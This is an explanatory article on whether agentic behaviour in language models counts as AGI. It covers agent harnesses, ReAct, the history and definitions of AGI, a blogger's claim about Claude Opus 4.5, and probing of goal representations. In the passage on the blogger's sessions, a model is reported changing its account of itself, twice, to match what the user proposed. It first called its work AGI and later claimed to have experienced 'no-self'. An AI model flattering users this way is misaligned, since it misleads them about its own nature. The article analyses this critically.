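# Whether agent-like behaviour in language models counts as AGI

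## Language models, agents and the term AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to AI systems with abilities about as broad as a person's, or broader. It has several competing definitions, which differ widely in how much they require. For most of its history the term described something hypothetical, but some people now apply it to language models. These are neural networks that learn to predict text, and developers usually train them further to follow instructions and complete tasks. They now carry out long pieces of work without stopping to ask a person for confirmation. Some observers and company leaders have called this AGI, while others see it as software following instructions.

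The disagreement is partly about the mechanism at work when a language model appears to pursue a goal. It is also about the words "agent" and "AGI", which came into use well before today's systems and have no settled meaning.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. It can write a command to delete a file, but another program has to run the command. That program is the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also calls it a "scaffold" and says it takes in inputs, manages tool calls and returns results. An agent, in the broad sense, is a system that chooses actions in an environment to reach a goal.

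The process runs as a loop. The harness first assembles a text containing general instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request. The model continues this text. Its continuation may contain a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format to search the web, open a file or run code. If it does, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends the whole text back to the model. The loop ends when the model produces an answer for the user instead of another tool call, or when the harness reaches a limit its designers set.

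OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this cycle in Codex, the company's software-writing agent, and says it is "at the heart of every AI agent". InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) explains that the Codex harness also has strategies for managing the text that the model receives, some of which its engineers worked out only after users reported bugs. The same harness can also run different models. An agent is therefore a combination of a model and a harness, and changing either one can change its behaviour.

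*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition of an agent in five steps. The system receives a high-level goal from a person, breaks it into sub-tasks without help, acts by calling tools or other agents, observes the results and updates its plan, and repeats this until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. Human oversight must also be much less frequent than the system's actions. Under this definition, working through many steps without asking for confirmation is part of what makes a system an agent, so it cannot also serve as evidence that the agent is AGI.

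The definition places the source of the goal outside the system, but Bent (2025) also allows goals that come from within it. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* sets three minimum requirements for an agent: a measurable effect on the environment, goal-directed behaviour, and some lasting representation of the environment's state. A basic chatbot does not qualify, because it only maps an input to an output. Bent notes that two researchers warned in 1995 that "agent" could become a "noise term", and that a 1999 textbook reported that the field had no accepted definition of the word. To avoid the philosophical question of whether a machine can act intentionally, Bent writes of "agenticness", the degree to which a system shows agent-like features. The term "agent-like behaviour" similarly describes what looks like goal pursuit and leaves open whether the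 system has goals.

### One loop, step by step

A widely used form of the loop is ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting"), which Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022). Their starting point is the general picture of an agent. At each time step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. It chooses the action by a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, a rule that gives the probability of each action in a given context. The context is the whole history so far:

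$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

ReAct's one change is to add the set $\mathcal{L}$ of all pieces of language to the set $\mathcal{A}$ of ordinary actions, so that the agent chooses from $\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$. The paper calls an action from $\mathcal{L}$ a "thought". A thought has no effect on the outside world and brings back no observation. It joins the context, $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, and so influences what the model writes next. "Thought" here is a label for a stretch of text, and its use is not evidence for or against anything actually thinking.

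For factual questions, Yao and colleagues gave the model three ordinary actions. It could search for a Wikipedia page and get back the first five sentences, look up the next sentence on that page containing a given string, or finish with an answer. One of their examples asks which magazine started first, *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women*. The model begins by writing a thought, a line of text saying that it needs to search for both magazines and compare their dates. It then searches for *Arthur's Magazine*, and the observation it gets back describes an American literary periodical that ran from 1844 to 1846. In its next thought, the model notes the year 1844 and plans to search for *First for Women*. That search returns a description of a women's magazine that began in 1989. The model compares the two years in a final thought and finishes with the answer, *Arthur's Magazine*.

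Yao and colleagues wrote that example by hand and placed it in the prompt with five others to show the model the pattern. They mainly used Google's PaLM-540B, which received no further training for these tests. Given a new question after the six examples, the model continued in the same format, and a small program supplied the Wikipedia text whenever an action called for it. The goal came from the question, but the model added subgoals, which are steps that a system sets itself on the way to a goal it was given, such as finding one date before the other.

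The thoughts help more on some tasks than on others. In Yao and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining Wikipedia passages, ReAct scored 27.4 percent, against 25.7 percent with actions alone. Reasoning without any lookup did slightly better than both, at 29.4 percent. The gap between ReAct and actions alone was much larger on ALFWorld, a text game in which the player does household chores, such as finding an object and examining it under a lamp. The best ReAct prompts succeeded in 71 percent of 134 unseen games, against 45 percent for the best prompts without thoughts. Without thoughts, the model often failed to split a chore into subgoals or lost track of where things were. A failure particular to ReAct was that the model sometimes repeated the same thought and action and could not get out of the loop.

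In one ALFWorld game, the model was failing because one of its thoughts contained a false statement. After a person deleted that sentence and added hints to a later thought, the model completed the task. The plan was part of the text, so anyone with access to the text could change it.

When a language model writes a sensible-looking plan and then reaches a correct result, this does not establish that the plan produced the result. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) varied the parts of the prompt separately and found that performance depended on how closely the worked examples resembled the task, not on mixing thoughts with actions or on what the thoughts contained. Changes as small as swapping in synonyms could upset the results. This finding is about prompting and does not automatically apply to models that developers have trained to use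 tools. Yao and colleagues had already found that, for smaller models, training on just 3,000 successful traces turned ReAct from the weakest of four methods into the best.

### Where the term AGI came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, who argued that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would make confrontations between armed states unstable. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that are at least as complex and fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need human intelligence. The definition does not require these systems to be conscious, and it does not mention their having goals of their own. The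 danger Gubrud described is a military machine that commanders can send into action "without delay or resistance", which hardly depends on the systems having such goals.

AI researchers arrived at the term separately around 2002, when Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to AI with broad abilities, at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI". In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Goertzel explained that this was too provocative because narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls not loving the phrase and learning of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

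The editors wanted to contrast AGI with narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task. The standard example was Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the new term as an attempt to return to the field's original goal of broadly capable, humanlike machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative. In her view, it divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time on limited problems, even though some of those problems, including games, later helped advance the whole field.

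The futurist Ray Kurzweil used an older term, "strong AI", in roughly this sense. Goertzel objected to it for two reasons. Its opposite, "weak AI", is an insulting name for a program that plays chess as well as Deep Blue. "Strong AI" also already had a fixed meaning in philosophy, where John Searle had used it for a thesis about whether a system that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. The term "AGI" was therefore chosen partly to separate breadth of ability from the question of whether a system has a mind.

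The two origins of the term AGI differ on whether it requires autonomy. An early description by Goertzel, quoted in jasmi.news' essay on the history of the term, *agi (disambiguation)*, requires the ability to solve varied problems and to learn to solve new ones, and also "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". Gubrud's paper required neither self-understanding nor autonomy. People disagree about language models on the same point, which is whether a system that does everything on request is missing something essential.

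Goertzel acknowledged other weaknesses in the term. No real system is completely general, since each will handle some kinds of problem better than others, and "intelligence" has no agreed meaning; Legg and a colleague once collected more than 70 definitions of it. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further. She told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist, "artificial or natural", because different problems need different abilities and some of those abilities conflict. If Gopnik is right, the term AGI cannot refer to a single property that a test might detect, and any usable definition must specify which abilities count.

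### Four families of definition

The definitions that matter for language models fall into four families, according to what they require.

- Performance definitions require a system to do a wide range of tasks at or above some human level, as in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which asks for systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work".
- Learning and goal-achievement definitions require a system to pick up new skills efficiently or to reach goals in environments it has not met before.
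- Self-set-goal definitions require goal generation, which means setting a new goal that no user or environment has supplied.
- Changing-value definitions require that a system's values, the standing preferences from which it derives goals and by which it ranks outcomes, can change lastingly through its own experience or reflection.

Some definitions are based on a system's effects. *AGI*, a briefing by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists two: $100 billion in profits, and economic growth of 10 percent a year. These are closest to the performance family, since they measure the results of a system's work regardless of where its goals came from.

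### Why an observation needs a definition

Suppose a model, given a new question, produced a trace just like the one about the two magazines. This would count for very little under a performance definition, because it is one easy lookup among the enormous range of tasks such definitions cover. Someone using a learning definition would ask how new the task was, and would find six worked examples in the prompt. The user supplied the question, so the trace contains subgoals but no goal generation. If the model's weights stayed fixed and the harness kept no memory of the task, no value changed in any lasting way.

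Every verdict there is negative because the task is so small, but the verdicts differ for larger tasks. For its own purposes, METR defines AGI as AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on complex projects that last for months. A system that did all this, but only on instruction, would be AGI by METR's definition and would fail any definition that requires self-set goals. Two people could agree on everything in a complete log of its work and still disagree about whether to call it AGI, without either being mistaken about the system. The same disagreement can arise over much more modest evidence, such as a January 2026 report of a model that finished a document-writing task without prompting at each step.

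Some disputes are about facts, and these are easier to settle. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of an agent's run from its outcome. An agent may end by telling the user that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Checking the database settles that question, though no similar check can settle whether AGI should require a system to have its own goals.

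People who accept the same definition of AGI can still reach opposite verdicts on the same system if the definition doesn't state what to measure and what result counts. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a graded scale of AGI that they meant to be practical, and rated several chatbots of the time as "emerging AGI". But as Scientific American points out, their paper does not specify which tasks to test or how many of them separate a general system from a narrow one. To that extent, it lacks an operational definition. The jasmi.news essay predicted that AGI would arrive with a company declaring it and everyone else arguing over whether it counts, and the declarations of September 2026 gave people an occasion for that argument.

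## Agent-like behaviour and what an observation of it can show

On 23 January 2026 a pseudonymous Japanese blogger, dosanko_tousan, asked Claude Opus 4.5 to make a handout for a clerk. The model finished without asking any questions, and the blogger told it that this was AGI. The resulting post, *AGI Was Not Something to 'Build' but Something That 'Emerged'* (2026), provides little evidence about language models. It is still worth reading closely because the blogger also published parts of the conversations behind it, so readers can follow how the blogger got from a completed task to a claim about AGI. The post is in Japanese and its English version is a machine translation, so the exact wording of any quotation is uncertain.

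### The document task

The session used instructions that the blogger calls v5.3, which are meant to remove three habits from a model's output: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), hallucination (presenting invented details as fact) and ritual (preambles and stock phrases). The blogger, who reports 20 years of meditation practice, bases this "subtraction" on the Buddhist idea that wisdom appears once worldly desires are gone.

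The request was one sentence long. The model fetched two of the blogger's earlier articles and chose to make a single page whose main message was that the reader could do everything by copying and pasting. It wrote and laid out the page in HTML and added a QR code. The first program it used to convert the page to a PDF returned an error, so it switched to another, which worked. It then put the file where the user could download it. The blogger summarises these steps but does not include a transcript.

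The blogger then told the model, "What you're doing is AGI", and added that the two of them had completed AGI without noticing. The model agreed at once. To support the claim, the blogger gave a four-part definition of AGI and matched each part to something in the session.

| Requirement | The blogger's explanation | Matching evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Not limited to specific tasks | Writing, layout, conversion and error handling within one job |
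| Autonomy | Independent judgement and execution | No request for confirmation |
| Adaptability | Responding to new situations | A change of PDF program after the error |
| Purpose understanding | Grasping an intention and acting on it | Work directed at "helping the clerk" |

Before publishing, the blogger asked OpenAI's GPT-5 about the case, using questions that Claude had drafted. GPT-5 answered that the observation alone could not count as AGI, because everything happened within one task, making a document, and the observed model did not reset its goal or generate a purpose of its own. It also said that nobody had observed a model of the outside world, or any update to a long-term value function (a standing measure of how good different outcomes are). GPT-5 added that an agent built on ReAct, or on the similar program AutoGPT, could probably do the same.

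The blogger accepted the criticism and no longer claims that AGI has arrived. The revised claim is that something is happening which current definitions of AGI cannot capture. As a provisional threshold, the blogger will not speak of AGI without goal generation or value updates, and now describes the document task as a "behavioral phase" just before that point. The threshold repeats GPT-5's second ground and part of its third, and the blogger gives no separate argument for it.

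### How much one session can support

If the model finishes a job like this unasked with probability $p$, one success is compatible, at the usual 5 percent level, with any $p$ from 0.05 to 1. The blogger also noticed the event only afterwards, and would probably not have written a post if the model had stopped to ask about the layout. Single runs were misleading in Higashida's *User-Grounded Fidelity Probes*, where three Claude models seemed to fall into distinct levels of ability when each had one try at a task, but not when each had five.

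The blogger attributes the smooth performance to v5.3 but did not give the same request to the same model without it. The post invites readers to verify the observation, but they cannot make this comparison under the same conditions because the blogger is keeping the prompt private as "material for negotiation".

The model's statements add no evidence. It called its work AGI only after the user did. The post also has a chapter in Claude's voice about what the episode was like, but the Claude session that wrote it had not done the task and was working from an earlier session's handover note. The blogger acknowledges this and labels the chapter as narrative literature.

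The appendix describes a more revealing exchange. While preparing to write, the blogger had the model practise meditation and asked whether it had broken through the sense of being an entity. The model wrote that it had perhaps stood at the entrance but had not broken through. The blogger suggested that for an AI the moment might be quiet, and that it had already experienced "no-self". The model then wrote that it had. Its account of itself had now twice changed to match what the user had just proposed, despite instructions designed to remove that tendency.

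GPT-5's verdict has a similar weakness, because it was asked to point out grounds for a "no" without hesitation. The blogger was also running a version of v5.3 on GPT that month. *How GPT Diagnosed Itself* (dosanko_tousan, 2026) prints that version in full, and one line forbids the model to agree with the user's claims. It is unknown whether GPT-5 was under that instruction when it judged the document task. This matters less because anyone can check GPT-5's reasons against the list of steps. The first two reasons clearly hold, and for the third it is enough that the blogger reports no such observation.

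The same blogger wrote an undated post, *Observation Record*, about a period of work with v5.3 that had seemed to reach AGI. It concludes that this was a misperception and that the model had generated no goals of its own. For the blogger, the decisive evidence was that the behaviour changed as soon as another person talked to the model. The post may not be a retraction, since it is unclear which post came first, but it does suggest that the user was supplying much of what the blogger had credited to the model.

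### The reply that nobody asked for autonomy

The blogger distinguishes v5.3 from ReAct and AutoGPT, which people designed to act autonomously. Because v5.3 contains "not a single instruction" to be autonomous and the blogger added no planner or memory, the blogger argues that any autonomy it showed must be emergent.

The claim about the wording may well be true, since the GPT version of the prompt bans preambles and displays of empathy and has no line on autonomy. But an instruction can produce autonomous behaviour without using the word. *The Essence of AI is a "Mirror"*, the same blogger's conceptual account of v5.3, lists "permission seeking" among the patterns to remove and gives "prompt immediate execution" as the remedy for another pattern, putting work off to a later session. The blogger's *From Addition to Subtraction* reproduces an ancestor of the private prompt, which tells the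 model to respond to "deep intent, not surface requests". A model that follows such instructions will ask for confirmation less often and guess more at what the user wants, which are two of the four things the blogger counted as evidence of AGI.

Other instructions may have come from the company. The system prompt that Anthropic publishes for its Claude apps includes an instruction to do its best with a query, "even if ambiguous", before asking for clarification. The programmer Simon Willison points out that these published prompts omit the tool descriptions the model also receives, so users of the apps cannot see everything the model has been told. Some products have much stronger instructions to act autonomously. Milco, in *Proceed Without Asking*, quotes a passage that the coding agent Claude Code displayed from its own system prompt, stating that the user is not watching and that it should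 carry out reversible actions without asking. Claude Code is a different product from the apps, and the blogger does not say which prompts were active in the document session. Still, a model can have an instruction to be autonomous that the user did not write and does not know about.

Even if there was no such instruction, training would be enough to explain the behaviour. Developers train models like this to use tools and finish tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the company's testers found the model handled ambiguity "without hand-holding", and Anthropic released it alongside new tools for longer-running agents. The session must also have had some kind of harness to fetch the articles and run the PDF converters. A model trained to use tools was given tools and used them to finish a small job, so the missing instruction is not evidence that anything emerged from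 v5.3.

Still, v5.3 may have had some effect. Without it, the model might have paused to ask about the structure of the page. An experiment could test this.

### What a replication would need

The experimenter would need the full v5.3 prompt, the exact model version, the tool descriptions and the two source articles. They would then send the model the same request in, say, 50 fresh sessions with v5.3 and 50 without it. Another 50 sessions with the "permission seeking" material deleted, if the private prompt contains any, would show whether that material causes the behaviour. The first PDF program should fail in every session, so that the model always has an error to recover from.

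Researchers should fix three measures in advance: how often the model asks for confirmation, delivers a usable file, and recovers from the error. The scorers should not know which prompt was used, and the transcripts should be public. Some requests should leave out a fact that the model cannot guess, such as which office the clerk works in, so that asking is right and going ahead without asking is a mistake. Without such cases, the test could not distinguish good judgement from a habit of never asking.

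If the model finished without asking for confirmation equally often in all conditions, the v5.3 prompt would not explain that behaviour. If it did so much more often with v5.3, the blogger would have evidence that the prompt reduces requests for confirmation. Neither result would help much in deciding whether the model is AGI, because the blogger's definition requires abilities that are "not limited to specific tasks", and testing for those would take many unrelated tasks.

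### Two ways of failing to fit a definition

The blogger's revised claim, that current definitions cannot capture the phenomenon, can mean two things. It can mean that the behaviour does not meet a definition, so the answer is no, just as the definition of a marathon excludes a ten-kilometre race. It can also mean that the definition has no way to describe the behaviour, so applying it gives no answer. The blogger needs to show the second, which would be a reason to revise the definition.

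A definition that depends on whether a system's goal came from its user would be hard to apply to some agents. An agent might reinterpret its assignment so often over months of work that nobody could say whether it was still pursuing a subgoal or had adopted a new goal.

Nothing like this happened in the document task. The user supplied the goal, and the model supplied subgoals. Its focus on helping the clerk was goal inference, or working out a goal that a user or an environment has already fixed but not stated. Its recovery from the error can also be described as an ordinary turn of the agent loop in which the result was an error message. GPT-5's category of a "highly designed tool-using agent" fits the whole episode. The record of the task therefore shows, at most, that the behaviour does not meet some definitions of AGI.

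Whether the behaviour counts as AGI depends on the definition. The behaviour passed every part of the blogger's own four-part test, but only because the blogger took "not limited to specific tasks" to include several steps of one task. Calling the behaviour a phase just before AGI is also a problem, because a phase is part of a sequence and a single session cannot show a sequence.

A more prominent dispute about the same model also concerned a definition of AGI. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, reports that the commentator Dean Ball called Claude Opus 4.5 basically AGI, or at least AGI by OpenAI's definition, and that Cotra and many others disagreed. Both sides could say what the definition required, but they disagreed about whether the model met it.

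### "Agent" and "agent-like"

The document task looks like the pursuit of a goal, even if it has no bearing on AGI. In *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), Wong distinguishes two ways of deciding whether a system that looks like an agent is one. The behavioural approach is only to watch the system and interact with it, as a field biologist would with a new species. The architectural approach is to look for the internal mechanisms that a capacity to act requires, as a physiologist would.

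The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" belongs to the behavioural approach. Dennett contrasts it with the physical stance, from which an observer explains a thermostat by following its circuit as the temperature changes, and the design stance, from which the observer explains it by its purpose of regulating a room's temperature. An observer taking the intentional stance attributes beliefs, desires and other mental states to a system, which is appropriate when the other two stances are not enough to make sense of its behaviour. In Wong's example, someone who knows that a woman likes Handel can predict that she will buy a ticket when the opera house puts on *Orlando*, without knowing anything about her biology. For Dennett, whether a system has beliefs and desires depends only on whether the intentional stance is appropriate for it.

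By this standard, the intentional stance is somewhat useful in the document task. An observer who knows only how the loop operates can predict that the model will produce more text after the error message, but not what that text will be. An observer who treats the model as wanting a finished PDF can correctly predict that it will try another converter. However, an observer who knows that developers train the model to complete tasks can make the same prediction from the design stance, so it is debatable whether the intentional stance is needed. The intentional stance also concerns only whether a system pursues a goal, not where the goal came from, so it does not capture the difference between the woman, whose taste for Handel is her own, and the model, whose user asked for the PDF.

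Wong's main worry about the behavioural approach is that people attribute agency too readily. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed that people see agency even in moving geometric shapes. Dennett's condition that the intentional stance must be needed offers some protection against this. But Wong argues that people would withdraw an attribution of agency, however convincing the behaviour, if they discovered that nothing inside the system could plausibly support it. The architectural approach, by contrast, is modelled on humans and other animals, so it may exclude agents that work in unfamiliar ways. Wong concludes that a judgement about an AI system has to draw on both approaches.

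One proposal from an online forum recommends writing that a model shows "goal-like behavior" instead of saying that it has a goal, while it remains an open question whether it has one. The proposer argues that a goal and goal-like behaviour have nearly the same effects, and that safety measures have to deal with the effects.

A commenter objected that the proposal has no rule for when "-like" may be dropped. Nobody writes that a bomb exhibited explosion-like behaviour or a computer calculation-like behaviour. The proposer had originally wanted the suffix to mark who authored a behaviour, but conceded that this would make even a calculator's work merely "calculation-like". The proposer then suggested dropping the suffix once someone has proved that the system has the capacity in question, or that it has a hidden, lasting and changeable memory that makes the capacity likely. Another commenter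 replied that current language models already pass both tests. The proposer disagreed but accepted that the boundary was fuzzy, and said this was intentional.

The objection is sound, and no general rule is likely to answer it, because the evidence needed to say that a system calculates differs from the evidence needed to say that it deceives. A writer can still use "agent-like" for behaviour that nobody has examined further, and say in each case what evidence would change the description. For the document task, that evidence would include signs that the model keeps to its aim when circumstances change and that it represents that aim internally.

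Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), would reject this search. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another and to things in particular social settings, rather than a property that a system has more or less of. The useful question is then when people start to treat a system as an agent. They also warn that talk of increasingly "agentic" AI is convenient for companies that may later want to shift blame onto their products. On this view, the document-task record is evidence about the blogger, who watched a file appear and attributed AGI to the system that made it. Their argument is strongest where agency means being answerable for what one does. Researchers can still investigate the narrower question of whether a model's internal state carries information about a goal, whatever people call the model.

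### Testing for a goal inside the model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights. They gave it mazes on square grids, written as text, and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The model could see the whole grid. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open rooms to dense mazes.

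A maze has a feature that a handout lacks, which is that a standard search algorithm can work out the best moves. Arghal and colleagues could therefore score each run by the share of its $T$ moves that were optimal:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\tau) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbf{1}\left[a_t \in \pi^*(s_t)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is the run, $a_t$ is the move the model made from square $s_t$, and $\pi^*(s_t)$ is the set of best moves from that square. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the move is in that set and 0 otherwise.

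The model made the best move 97.3 percent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 percent on the largest. It was right every time when there were no obstacles and 66.6 percent of the time in the densest mazes. Mirroring or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which is evidence that the model was not relying on accidental features of the layout.

The most telling behavioural tests involved a key. When the model needed the key to open a locked door, it fetched it and reached the goal in every run. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another maze, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key in 67.3 percent of runs. It reached the goal in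 71.4 percent, against 75.5 percent in the same maze without a key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys matter. An observer who saw only the runs with a door would have thought the model pursued its goal more consistently than it did.

They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. They then trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict from these numbers what each square of the grid contained. The probe was right for about 70 percent of squares, and for 75.7 percent at best. A simpler probe, which could detect only linear patterns, was right for 39.1 percent on the same grids. The reconstructed maps were blurred. They usually marked the goal's true square as the goal, but often marked its neighbours too, and they showed walls poorly. The best single guess for the position of the goal or the agent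 was less than two steps off on average.

The researchers used these maps to check whether a wrong move was reasonable given what the model seemed to represent. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that many failures came from a faulty picture of the maze and not from a lack of goal pursuit. That is plausible but not certain, because there are only four possible moves and often more than one is optimal, so some of the overlap would arise by chance. Overall, the moves also fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one, at about 87 percent against 82.5. The researchers attribute this to reducing a blurred map to one position each for the agent and the goal. The fit improved when they allowed several candidate positions, though that may also make it easier for a move to count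 as right.

A second probe predicted the next ten moves at once. It got the next move right 66.5 percent of the time using activations recorded just after the model had written out its reasoning, and 41.5 percent of the time using activations from before the reasoning. Guessing would give 25 percent. The earlier activations were better for predicting longer sequences. With them, the probe got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 percent of cases, against about 0.1 percent for guessing. So the activations carried some information about a route, mostly about the next step or two.

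A probe can find information that the model does not use. To test for this, Arghal and colleagues altered the activations directly, as if the agent or goal were on a different square. The model's moves changed only when they altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer at the places where the probes had read the maps had no effect. The link between the maps and the model's behaviour is therefore still a correlation.

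The result also comes from one fairly small model in a toy world, with a goal given in the prompt. When the researchers hid parts of the maze, both GPT-OSS-20B and the much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking retraced their steps needlessly and walked towards dead ends they had already seen. The researchers set those runs aside because they could not tell whether the models lacked ability or were not pursuing the goal. The document task is more like the hidden maze than the fully visible one, since the model could not see in advance that the first converter would fail.

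Some of the method would also work with Claude Opus 4.5. An experimenter could leave an attractive but irrelevant template among the files, as a counterpart to the useless key, or change what the clerk needs halfway through and see whether the handout changes accordingly. Outsiders could not use the probes, because Anthropic does not publish the model's weights.

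## AGI defined by breadth and level of performance

Under performance definitions, whether a system counts as AGI depends on how many kinds of task it can do and how well it does them. Whether it represents a goal internally, which Arghal and colleagues investigated with their mazes, does not matter. Four of these definitions matter most for language models: OpenAI's Charter, Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, a score derived from human intelligence tests, and a standard that four academics defended in *Nature* in February 2026. The same model can count as AGI under one of these definitions but not under another.

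### The OpenAI Charter

In its Charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at ...". Such a system must need little supervision and must do better than people, not just as well, across most of the work that has economic value. The Charter does not require the system to choose its own goals, so one that only follows instructions could qualify.

Several words in OpenAI's definition are open to interpretation. "Most" work could mean most occupations, most working hours or most of the wages paid, and "humans" could mean average workers or leading specialists. It is also unclear whether physical work counts. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced Levels of AGI, points out that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which suggests that physical work does not. The paper also objects that some abilities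 people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value.

dosanko_tousan, the blogger who reported the document task, quoted the Charter's definition but then applied the four-part one instead. The substitution matters because none of the four parts requires a comparison with people. Under the Charter, someone would have to show that the model makes better handouts than a person does, and that it has a similar advantage in most other paid work. The session offers evidence only about autonomy, and only for one short job.

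### Cotra's case against Claude Opus 4.5

In January 2026, Cotra disputed Dean Ball's claim that Claude Opus 4.5 met the Charter definition, arguing that the model could not yet do a number of useful cognitive things that people do, such as managing a profitable vending machine. The example proves little by itself, since a system could be bad at running vending machines and still outperform people at most work.

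Cotra's stronger argument, made in a footnote, is that AI agents lag behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory. Cotra thinks this explains why they do worse on long, open-ended projects even though they beat human experts at one-shot tasks, and that a better harness would not fully fix it. Most jobs last for months or years and require people to learn as they go, so this weakness would affect a large part of the economy. The document task was a one-shot task, the kind Cotra already accepted that models do well.

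Models have improved considerably since then. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The top score rose from 155 in December 2025 to 162 in June 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It can work alone for days on tasks that span several occupations, according to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu about why people still hesitate to call the model AGI.

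The same article reports that GPT-6 Astra can work independently for about 12 hours if a 50 percent success rate is acceptable, but for only 70 minutes if the rate has to be 80 percent. Its results also vary widely by type of task. A second Huxiu article, *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026), reports 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. The model scored 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of complex professional tasks, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which is closer to real office processes.

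These scores suggest that the gap Cotra described has narrowed but not closed, though they do not settle the matter because they do not compare AI with human workers. Huxiu reports that an AI running a shop in San Francisco lost $62,000 in its first four months, after falling behind on the rent and approving staff leave too readily. One shop's losses are weak evidence about the best current models, but this is the same kind of failure as Cotra's vending machine. Whether today's agents meet the Charter definition depends partly on how reliable the work has to be. A 50 percent success rate can be useful to a programmer who can test the result and try again, but it is little use to someone filing a tax return.

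Cotra mostly avoids the term AGI and proposes a different milestone, a "completely self-sufficient AI population". If every human died, these AI systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely, along with the robots, power stations and chip factories they depend on. Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. The milestone depends on what people have built and put into use, as well as on what AI systems can do.

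### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues argue that a system able to do the required tasks should count as AGI even if nobody uses it, because legal or social obstacles can keep a capable system out of use. They also replace a single threshold for AGI with a scale that combines performance (how well a system does a task) and generality (the range of tasks it does that well).

| Level | Required performance | General systems at this level in 2023 |
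|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | None |

From level 2 upwards, Morris and colleagues compare a system with people who have the relevant skill. A model's written English, for example, is judged only against that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A system can reach the top level of performance without being general. They place AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at level 5 among narrow systems because it does one task better than the world's leading scientists.

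The rule for general systems can be written as a formula. Let $T$ be the set of cognitive tasks, $q(t)$ the system's percentile on task $t$, and $\theta$ the percentile that a level requires. The system reaches that level if

$$\frac{|\{t \in T : q(t) \geq \theta\}|}{|T|} \geq \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks on which it must perform that well. Morris and colleagues give values for $\theta$ but do not specify $T$ or $\alpha$. They expect $\alpha$ to be very high but probably below 100 percent, since no person is good at everything either. They do insist that $T$ include metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help.

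The levels make other definitions comparable. Morris and colleagues judge that the Charter's threshold best fits "Exceptional AGI" and that many of the others are closest to "Competent AGI". Two people who both say AGI requires human-level performance could therefore mean thresholds that are two levels apart.

Autonomy has a separate scale, from 0, where a person does everything, to 5, where the AI is fully autonomous. At level 2 the AI plays a substantial part but only when a person calls on it, and at level 4 it leads the work while a person gives guidance. More capable systems make higher levels of autonomy practical, but designers and users choose the level and may choose a low one for a very capable system.

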